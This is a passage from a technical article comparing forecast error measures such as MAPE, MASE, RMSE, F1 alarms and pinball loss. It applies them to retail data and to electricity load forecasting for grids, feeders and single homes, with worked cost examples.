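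The measures disagree more when their optimal forecasts differ, as with the irregular demand above. They also differ in how stable their rankings are. The M5 data contain 30,490 series at the lowest level, each giving the sales of one product in one store, and their totals at 11 higher levels, up to the sales of all stores together. Hewamalage and colleagues randomly split the lowest-level series into two halves 76 times, compared the rankings of the top 50 competition entries on the two halves each time, and averaged the results.

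| Measure | Correlation, every level counts equally | Correlation, every series counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| WAPE, averaged over series | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| sMAPE | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| MASE | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| RMSSE | 0.70 | 0.99 |

When every level counts equally, the single series of total sales has as much weight as all the lowest-level series together, and the ranking depends heavily on a few series. MASE and RMSSE are then the least stable measures. Hewamalage and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because their divisors are calculated from past data. They acknowledge that a stable measure is not necessarily the right one, since ranking the entries alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

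The choice of measure can also determine whether a company's forecasting process looks worthwhile. Davydenko and Fildes compared the software's monthly forecasts for 412 products of a consumer goods manufacturer with the versions that experts had adjusted.

| Measure | Software | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median APE | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| WAPE, averaged over products | 36% | 37% |
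| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The adjustments made the forecasts 19% worse by MAPE and 10% better by AvgRelMAE. The conflict comes from upward adjustments, which raised the MAPE from 38.9% to 61.5% but lowered the MAE slightly on average. When an expert raises a forecast and sales turn out low, MAPE divides a large error by a small number. Across all adjustments, trimming 2% of the percentage errors reduces the increase in MAPE from 9.0 to 2.7 percentage points, so a few extreme cases account for about 70% of the increase.

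## What the choice of measure changes in load forecasting

For a national load, most measures lead to the same choice of forecast. They disagree more as the load gets smaller, and for a single home the measure can determine whether the best-scoring forecast includes an evening peak.

### Whole power systems

MAPE's downward bias is less than a tenth of one per cent at the accuracy typical of national forecasts a day ahead. Its extra weight on quiet hours also matters little, because a large load never falls far below its average. To see how little, suppose the size of the absolute error does not depend on the load. MAPE is then the MAE multiplied by the average of 1/A, while WAPE is the MAE divided by the average of A, so

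MAPE/WAPE = mean(A) · mean(1/A)

For a lognormal load this equals 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation, or standard deviation divided by mean. *FETS Benchmark* lists the CV of each series it uses, which gives these ratios:

| Load | CV | MAPE divided by WAPE |
|---|---|---|
| California | 0.189 | 1.04 |
| France | 0.216 | 1.05 |
| Ten German homes combined | 0.511 | 1.26 |
| One house in Lower Saxony | 1.231 | 2.5 |
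| One German home | 1.602 | 3.6 |

A forecast for France with a WAPE of 2% would therefore have a MAPE of about 2.1%, and a forecast for the last home with a WAPE of 40% would have a MAPE of more than 140%. The ratios are rough because errors usually grow with the load, which brings MAPE closer to WAPE, while readings close to zero can make the gap much larger than it would be under a lognormal distribution.

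A system operator still needs more than a MAPE. Koponen, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance*, point out that the operator is mainly concerned with the largest error to expect, not the average one. Operators also set their alarm thresholds in megawatts, as AEMO does for low demand in South Australia. MAPE is usually harmless for large regions, but South Australia is an exception because rooftop solar now takes its demand to zero and below.

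### Local feeders

On a sunny day, a feeder with many solar panels sends power back to the grid. Its readings pass through zero, which rules out MAPE and the log ratio. In *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 200 German feeders, each serving 36 homes on average, with forecasts for every quarter-hour up to four days ahead. They scored the models by MAE and RMSE in kilowatts and by several measures for quantile forecasts.

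Kaas and colleagues consider MAE and RMSE insufficient for a network company. High loads are rare, so they hardly affect an average over the year, yet they determine whether a cable overloads. Managers without a background in machine learning also find these measures hard to interpret. Kaas and colleagues therefore added a measure that treats the forecast as an alarm.

The idea comes from the cable's fuse, which melts if the current stays above a certain level for a certain time. The level provides the threshold and the time provides the averaging window. A fuse rated at 250 amperes, for example, corresponds to 3 · 230 V · 250 A, or 172.5 kW. Loads above the fuse rating were too rare for a proper test, so the researchers set the threshold at 40% of each feeder's highest reading and averaged the load over one hour. They then counted how often the actual load and the forecast exceeded the threshold.

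Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of actual peaks that the forecast caught. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + missed + false alarms)

On the example day, the forecast catches 12 critical quarter-hours, misses 17 and raises 8 false alarms, which gives a precision of 60%, a recall of 41% and an F1 score of 49%.

This measure ranks some models differently from the MAE:

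| Model | MAE (kW) | Rank by MAE | F1, consumption peaks | Rank by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.84 | 1 | 0.750 | 1 |
| XGBoost without recent load | 5.02 | 6 | 0.525 | 9 |
| Average of the last four weeks | 5.32 | 7 | 0.688 | 5 |

XGBoost, which builds forecasts from many small decision trees, was given the weather, the calendar and a description of the feeder here, but no past readings. It had a lower MAE than the four-week average but was the worst of the nine models at predicting when consumption would be high. A network company that chose between these two by MAE would pick XGBoost, the worse one for managing overloads.

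The F1 score gives a missed peak the same weight as a false alarm, although a missed peak can damage equipment and a false alarm may only restrict a few car chargers for an hour. A variant, the F2 score, counts each miss four times as heavily as a false alarm. On the illustrative day, the F2 score is 44%.

The equal weighting also leads to an odd result for quantile forecasts. When Kaas and colleagues used each model's 95th percentile as the alarm, the best F1 score went to an older model, Chronos-Bolt, whose range from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained only 62% of the readings instead of 90%. A true 95th percentile is high by design and raises many false alarms, so a model probably improves its F1 score by setting its upper percentile too low.

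### Single homes

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compares 24 forecasting set-ups on ESHED-38, a public dataset of daily consumption in 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. It uses sMAPE instead of MAPE because MAPE is undefined on days with no consumption. Its main measure is MASE, because the homes differ so much in size, with median consumption ranging from about 7 kWh a day in the smallest to 36 kWh in the largest.

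The dataset has 70,718 daily readings, of which 90 are exactly zero and another 334 are below 1 kWh. Leaving out only the zeros would remove about a fifth of the days that can distort a percentage error. If a home uses 0.1 kWh and the forecast is 10 kWh, the APE is 9,900%, and one such day in a year adds 27 percentage points to the home's MAPE. The sMAPE for that day is 196%, which adds about half a point. Even if every reading below 1 kWh had the maximum sMAPE of 200%, they would add only 1.2 points to the average over the whole dataset. This cap makes sMAPE insensitive to very bad forecasts, but it is useful here because Neupane thinks most of these days were power cuts or absences.

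These are some of the results for forecasts one to seven days ahead. The last column is a scaled version of the CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution.

| Forecast | MAE (kWh) | sMAPE | MASE | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 5.53 | 30.1% | 0.673 | 0.528 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 5.52 | 30.0% | 0.674 | 0.529 |
| N-HiTS | 5.66 | 30.8% | 0.691 | 0.545 |
| XGBoost | 5.65 | 30.6% | 0.688 | 0.564 |
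| Same weekday last week | 7.05 | 38.2% | 0.861 | 0.696 |
| Previous reading | 7.04 | 37.7% | 0.859 | 0.814 |

The three point measures agree almost perfectly, although one is in kilowatt-hours, one is relative to each day's values and one is relative to each home's past. The CRPS, in the last column, differs from them. XGBoost has a slightly lower MAE than the neural network N-HiTS but a worse CRPS, because its 80% intervals contained only 74% of the readings. Repeating the previous reading is as good as repeating last week's by MAE but much worse by CRPS, because its intervals are far too wide. For these homes, the choice between scoring a point and scoring a distribution mattered more than the choice of how to scale the point error.

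Last week's reading has a MASE of 0.861, even though it is the naive forecast that provides the divisor. The score is below 1 because the test year was calmer than the years before it, so it does not show a 14% improvement on a naive forecast. Neupane therefore also divided each model's MASE by that of the naive forecast over the same test days and took the geometric mean over homes. On this scale Chronos-2 scores 0.780, a 22% improvement on the naive forecast.

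The error measure used in training also affects a model's forecasts. In an early run, Neupane trained the tree models to minimise squared error and treated their output as the median, but 57% of the readings fell below it because squared error had pulled the forecasts above the median, towards the mean. Training the models on absolute error reduced that share to 51%.

### A peak at the wrong hour

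Hourly forecasts of small loads have a difficulty that daily totals hide. Suppose a home draws 0.5 kW from 6 to 10 p.m., except between 7 and 8, when somebody cooks and the load rises to 3.5 kW. One forecaster predicts a flat 0.5 kW. Another predicts the peak at the correct height but an hour late.

The flat forecast is wrong by 3 kW in one hour, while the late forecast is wrong by 3 kW in two hours, too low when the peak occurs and too high an hour later. Forecasters call this the double penalty.

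| Measure | Flat forecast | Peak one hour late |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.75 kW | 1.5 kW |
| RMSE | 1.5 kW | 2.1 kW |
| WAPE | 60% | 120% |
| sMAPE | 37.5% | 75% |
| Mean absolute log error | 49 log points | 97 log points |
| MAPE | 21% | 171% |

The forecast with no peak scores better than the late forecast on every measure. Changing the divisor cannot fix this, because all these measures compare the forecast and the load hour by hour. MAPE widens the gap because it divides the late forecast's second error by the low load after the peak, which makes its score eight times as bad as the flat forecast's. The F1 score has the same problem, because an alarm at the wrong hour counts as both a missed peak and a false alarm.

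Haben and co-authors (2014) proposed an adjusted error that allows small shifts in time. Before comparing the forecast with the load, it rearranges the forecast values in the way that gives the lowest error, but no value may move by more than w time steps. With absolute errors, the measure is

Adjusted error = min over π of Σ |F(π(t)) − A(t)|, with |π(t) − t| ≤ w

where π is a rearrangement of the hours. If w is one hour, the late forecast has an adjusted error of zero, while the flat forecast still has a total error of 3 kWh.

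This changes which forecast is best when the timing is uncertain. Suppose the peak is certain to occur but equally likely in each of the four hours. In any given hour, the load is then 0.5 kW with a probability of 75%, so a flat forecast of 0.5 kW minimises the expected MAE. A flat forecast of 1.25 kW, the mean, minimises the expected squared error. Neither forecast includes the peak. Under the adjusted error, a forecast with a 3.5 kW peak in the second hour does better. Its error is zero if the peak comes in the first three hours and 6 kWh if it comes in the fourth, for an average of 1.5 kWh, compared with 3 kWh for a flat 0.5 kW.

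The allowance is somewhat arbitrary, and a wide window can hide errors that matter. If the price of electricity rises at eight, a forecast that puts the peak on the wrong side of eight produces the wrong bill. The rearrangement can also change the order of the values and break up a long peak. Koponen and colleagues mention two alternatives. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses the time axis, and the earth mover's distance measures how far energy has to move to turn the forecast into the actual load.

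### Two benchmarks with different divisors

Studies can seem to contradict each other when readers overlook the divisor in the error measure. In *FETS Benchmark*, Chronos-2 has a median NRMSE of 0.472 without training on the data, against 0.611 for XGBoost models trained on each series. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) tested five pretrained models on data from Texas, found errors of 7.7% to over 14% without further training, and judged them far too high for grid operation. If the divisor is ignored, the first study appears to recommend models with errors of 47% while the second rejects models with errors of 8%.

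*FETS Benchmark* divides the RMSE by the mean absolute reading in the period being forecast. Za'ter and Hodge divide the MAE by the highest reading in the series, which gives a much smaller number, especially for solar power, because its output is zero all night. Dividing by the maximum makes the best untrained model's solar error of 9.25% look similar to a load error of 7.77%. If a solar farm's average output is a quarter of its maximum, the solar error is 37% of average output. If a load averages 60% of its maximum, the load error is 13% of average load.

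The figures also cover different things. *FETS Benchmark* combines 54 series, including prices, wind farms and emergency reserves, and only four of them are in its load category. In that category Chronos-2 has a median NRMSE of 0.038 and XGBoost 0.063. The range that Za'ter and Hodge give also includes wind and solar power, and for load alone it is 7.77% to 12.25%. They also report RMSEs, so the load results can go on a common scale if we assume that the average load in Texas was 60% of the maximum:

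| Load forecasts | RMSE as published | RMSE divided by average load |
|---|---|---|
| FETS, Chronos-2 without training | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| FETS, XGBoost | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Texas, five models without training | 12.3–17.3% | 21–29% |
| Texas, the same models after training | 4.1–4.3% | 6.8–7.2% |

Using the same divisor therefore makes the disagreement about load larger. The most likely remaining cause is how much past data the models received. *FETS Benchmark* supplied at least 672 readings, or a week of quarter-hours, and found that errors kept falling up to about 2,000 readings. Za'ter and Hodge supplied at most twice the forecast horizon, which is two days of five-minute readings. If those days are Saturday and Sunday, the input contains no data on how Monday differs. The model with the highest error, Tiny Time Mixer, could accept only 256 readings, less than one day. The Texas study also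 used older models and forecast separate zones instead of whole systems.

One verdict compares models and the other judges whether the errors are acceptable, so they do not directly contradict each other. A model can beat XGBoost and still be too inaccurate for a control room, though Za'ter and Hodge do not say what error would be acceptable. The studies' results on extra training do conflict. In Texas, it reduced the MAE of the best model's load forecasts from 7.77% to 2.82% of the maximum. In *FETS Benchmark*, it raised the median NRMSE of Chronos-2 for load from 0.038 to 0.140. *FETS Benchmark* trained Chronos-2 on one series at a time, but the model's developers recommend such training only for collections of roughly a hundred series or more.

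The FETS divisor is also sensitive to low readings, as MAPE is, because it uses only the period being forecast, which can be as short as a day. One type of German reserve is active in only 2.3% of quarter-hours, and on many days its average is almost zero. For reserves and similar series, a tenth of the NRMSEs for Chronos-2 are above 48 million. The researchers avoid the problem by reporting medians. An analyst who averaged daily NRMSEs for a house would have the same problem when the family was on holiday.

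### What forecast errors cost

Koponen and colleagues compared error measures with estimates of what the errors cost in the Finnish electricity system. They considered the electricity market, the network, and customers with batteries.

On the electricity market, a company pays for the difference between the electricity it bought and the amount its customers used, so only its total error matters. If the errors of its separate forecasts are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Koponen and colleagues assumed that the company's other errors had a standard deviation of 3 MW. Adding a customer group with an error of 1 MW raises the total to √(3² + 1²), or 3.16 MW, and adding one with an error of 2 MW raises it to 3.61 MW, so doubling the group's error almost quadruples the amount it adds to the total.

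They simulated this for a group with about 18 MW of controllable load, using 200 random series of errors over four years and actual balancing prices. The average cost did rise with the square of the group's error as long as that error was small, which they take as support for RMSE over MAE and MAPE. With a good forecasting model, the errors cost only €0.53 per house per year. The cost varied enormously between simulations because most of it depended on the errors during a few price spikes.

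The support for RMSE is weaker than it looks. In the Finnish system at the time, a company that had bought too little paid the balancing price for the shortfall, and one that had bought too much received the same price for the surplus. A company whose errors were random and unrelated to the price therefore gained about as much as it lost on average, and its main cost was a fee of €0.50 per MWh of total imbalance. The squared relationship follows from the assumption that the errors are independent. Real errors are more expensive if they coincide with price spikes, as when a cold evening raises every customer's load above the forecast. Koponen and colleagues acknowledge that large errors can raise the balancing price and that their simulation leaves out this effect. They also note that errors cost much more in countries with separate prices for shortages and surpluses.

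The harm a forecast error does to the network depends on the load at the time. According to British figures, removing 1 MWh of load saves 0.11 MWh of transmission losses at peak but only 0.024 MWh when the system is at 60% of peak. An unforeseen extra megawatt-hour therefore wastes over four times as much energy at peak as at 60% of peak. Heat also ages the insulation of cables and transformers, at a rate that grows exponentially with temperature. Most forecast errors do almost no harm to the network because the equipment is well below its limits. The harmful ones are under-forecasts near the limit, when the operator does not know to act. MAPE gives these errors the least weight per kilowatt.

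The battery study covered 500 Finnish customers, each with a simulated 6 kWh battery. Each customer's bill included a charge of €7.23 per kW, including tax, on the highest hourly load of the month. The controller discharged the battery when the load was forecast to exceed the month's peak so far, and otherwise bought power when prices were low. Koponen and colleagues took a real forecast for each customer and scaled its errors from 0% to 200% in steps of 20%. They then tested how well a straight-line fit on each error measure predicted the percentage saved on the bill.

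| Measure | Usable results out of 5,500 | Average miss (percentage points of savings) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 1,310 | 1.25 |
| NRMSE | 5,500 | 1.61 |
| MAE | 5,500 | 1.62 |
| RMSE | 5,500 | 1.63 |
| MAE of the 12 monthly peaks | 5,500 | 1.70 |

MAPE seems to predict the savings best, but it could be calculated for only a quarter of the results, so its figure cannot be compared with the others. Koponen and colleagues slightly prefer MAE, because savings did not fall consistently as NRMSE rose. The last row is the most useful for someone designing a measure, because it shows that an error calculated from 12 hours of the year predicted the savings almost as well as one calculated from all 8,760.

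The design cannot show which measure is best for choosing a forecast. Multiplying a customer's errors by 1.2 raises the MAE, RMSE and MAPE by exactly 20%, so all three rank that customer's forecasts in the same order. The differences in the table come entirely from comparisons between customers. A stronger test would give each customer several forecasts with different kinds of error, such as one with late peaks and one with low peaks, and check which measure gives the lowest error to the forecast that saves the most money.

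### When a shortfall costs more than a surplus

These cases suggest that under-forecasting does more harm than over-forecasting when equipment is near its limit, when reserves are scarce or when a single peak sets the bill. Over-forecasting can be the greater risk on a feeder with a lot of solar power, where a net load below the forecast at noon means that more power flows back than expected.

If the two costs are known, they determine the best forecast. Let each kilowatt of shortfall cost u and each kilowatt of surplus cost v. Raising the forecast by a small amount saves u whenever the load would have been higher and costs v whenever it would have been lower. The best forecast balances the two:

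u · P(A > F) = v · P(A < F)

so the probability that the load is below the forecast should be u/(u + v). If a shortfall costs three times as much as a surplus, the best forecast is the 75th percentile. The matching error measure is the pinball loss, which for a percentile q (written as a fraction) is

q · (A − F) if the load exceeds the forecast, and (1 − q) · (F − A) otherwise

Suppose the load on a feeder is lognormal with a median of 100 kW and a σ of 0.3. The table gives the expected MAPE of four forecasts and their expected cost when a shortfall costs €3 per kW and a surplus €1.

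| Forecast | Value | Expected MAPE | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE optimum | 91 kW | 23.6% | €65 |
| Median | 100 kW | 24.7% | €54 |
| Mean | 105 kW | 26.1% | €50 |
| 75th percentile | 122 kW | 35.8% | €44 |

MAPE ranks the forecasts in the opposite order to their cost. MAE and RMSE do better, but the median scores best on MAE and the mean on RMSE, and better forecasting doesn't make either equal to the 75th percentile. The median also scores best on both the absolute and squared log ratios here. A forecaster needs either a measure that weights over- and under-forecasts unequally or a full distribution from which the user can read the right percentile.

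Choosing which percentile to forecast requires at least a rough idea of what shortfalls and surpluses cost. A company pays 24% more than it needs to if it forecasts the 75th percentile when the two cost the same, or the median when shortfalls cost three times as much. A percentile far from the median is the best forecast only if the costs are very unequal. For the 95th percentile, which Kaas and colleagues use for consumption peaks, a shortfall must cost 19 times as much as a surplus.

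### Three worked choices

Suppose a system operator faces demand of 30,000 MW for 18 hours and 45,000 MW for the six peak hours. One model's forecast is off by 300 MW in the ordinary hours and 1,800 MW too low at peak. Another model's forecast is off by 600 MW in the ordinary hours and 900 MW too low at peak.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 1.75% | 2.0% |
| MAE | 675 MW | 675 MW |
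| RMSE | 937 MW | 687 MW |
| Shortfall at peak | 1,800 MW | 900 MW |

The first model has the lower MAPE, the second has the lower RMSE, and their MAEs are equal. The operator should choose the second, because the first needs twice as much reserve. A sensible report would give the RMSE and the errors in the highest-demand hours, both in megawatts, and could keep MAPE as a familiar summary. To decide how much reserve to hold, the operator needs a forecast of an upper percentile of demand, scored by pinball loss. An operator that accepts a shortage in one hour out of a hundred needs the 99th percentile.

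A retailer with 10,000 small customers buys electricity for all of them together, so it should score the forecast of the total. For lognormal homes like those in the earlier example, with a median of 1 kW and a σ of 0.7, forecasting the median gives an MAE of 0.66 kW per home and forecasting the mean gives 0.70 kW. Forecasting the median also gives the better WAPE and MASE, but the forecasts add up to a total that is 22% too low, or about 2,800 kW for this retailer. If power bought at the last minute costs an extra €20 per MWh, the shortfall costs €56 in that hour.

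The retailer should therefore use the RMSE of the total in megawatts, and check for bias with the ratio of total forecast to total load. This ratio can rank models differently from other measures. In *FETS Benchmark*, XGBoost did best on it, although pretrained models led on all the other measures. If shortages and surpluses have different prices, the retailer should buy a percentile of the total instead of its mean.

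Under the Finnish charge, the home with the 3.5 kW peak at seven would pay €7.23 per kW for its highest hour of the month. If this evening sets the month's peak and a battery can lower it to 1.5 kW, the home would save €14.46. But a battery controller using the flat forecast would sell or use the stored energy in the afternoon, because the forecast shows no peak to save it for, and the home would save nothing on the peak charge.

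The value of the late forecast depends on the controller. If the battery follows a fixed schedule, it discharges at eight, after the peak has passed, and again saves nothing. If the controller keeps 2 kWh ready for the whole evening and responds to the meter, the late forecast saves the full €14.46, as much as a perfect one. The MAE ranks the flat forecast first in both cases. The adjusted error with a one-hour window matches the savings only for the second controller.

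The owner's best measure is therefore the bill. The owner needs only a few months of past readings to run the controller with each candidate forecast and compare the monthly charges. If that is too much work, the error in each month's highest hour is a reasonable substitute. This measure uses only 12 values a year, so one unusual evening can change the result. The owner should therefore test it on many homes before choosing a model.
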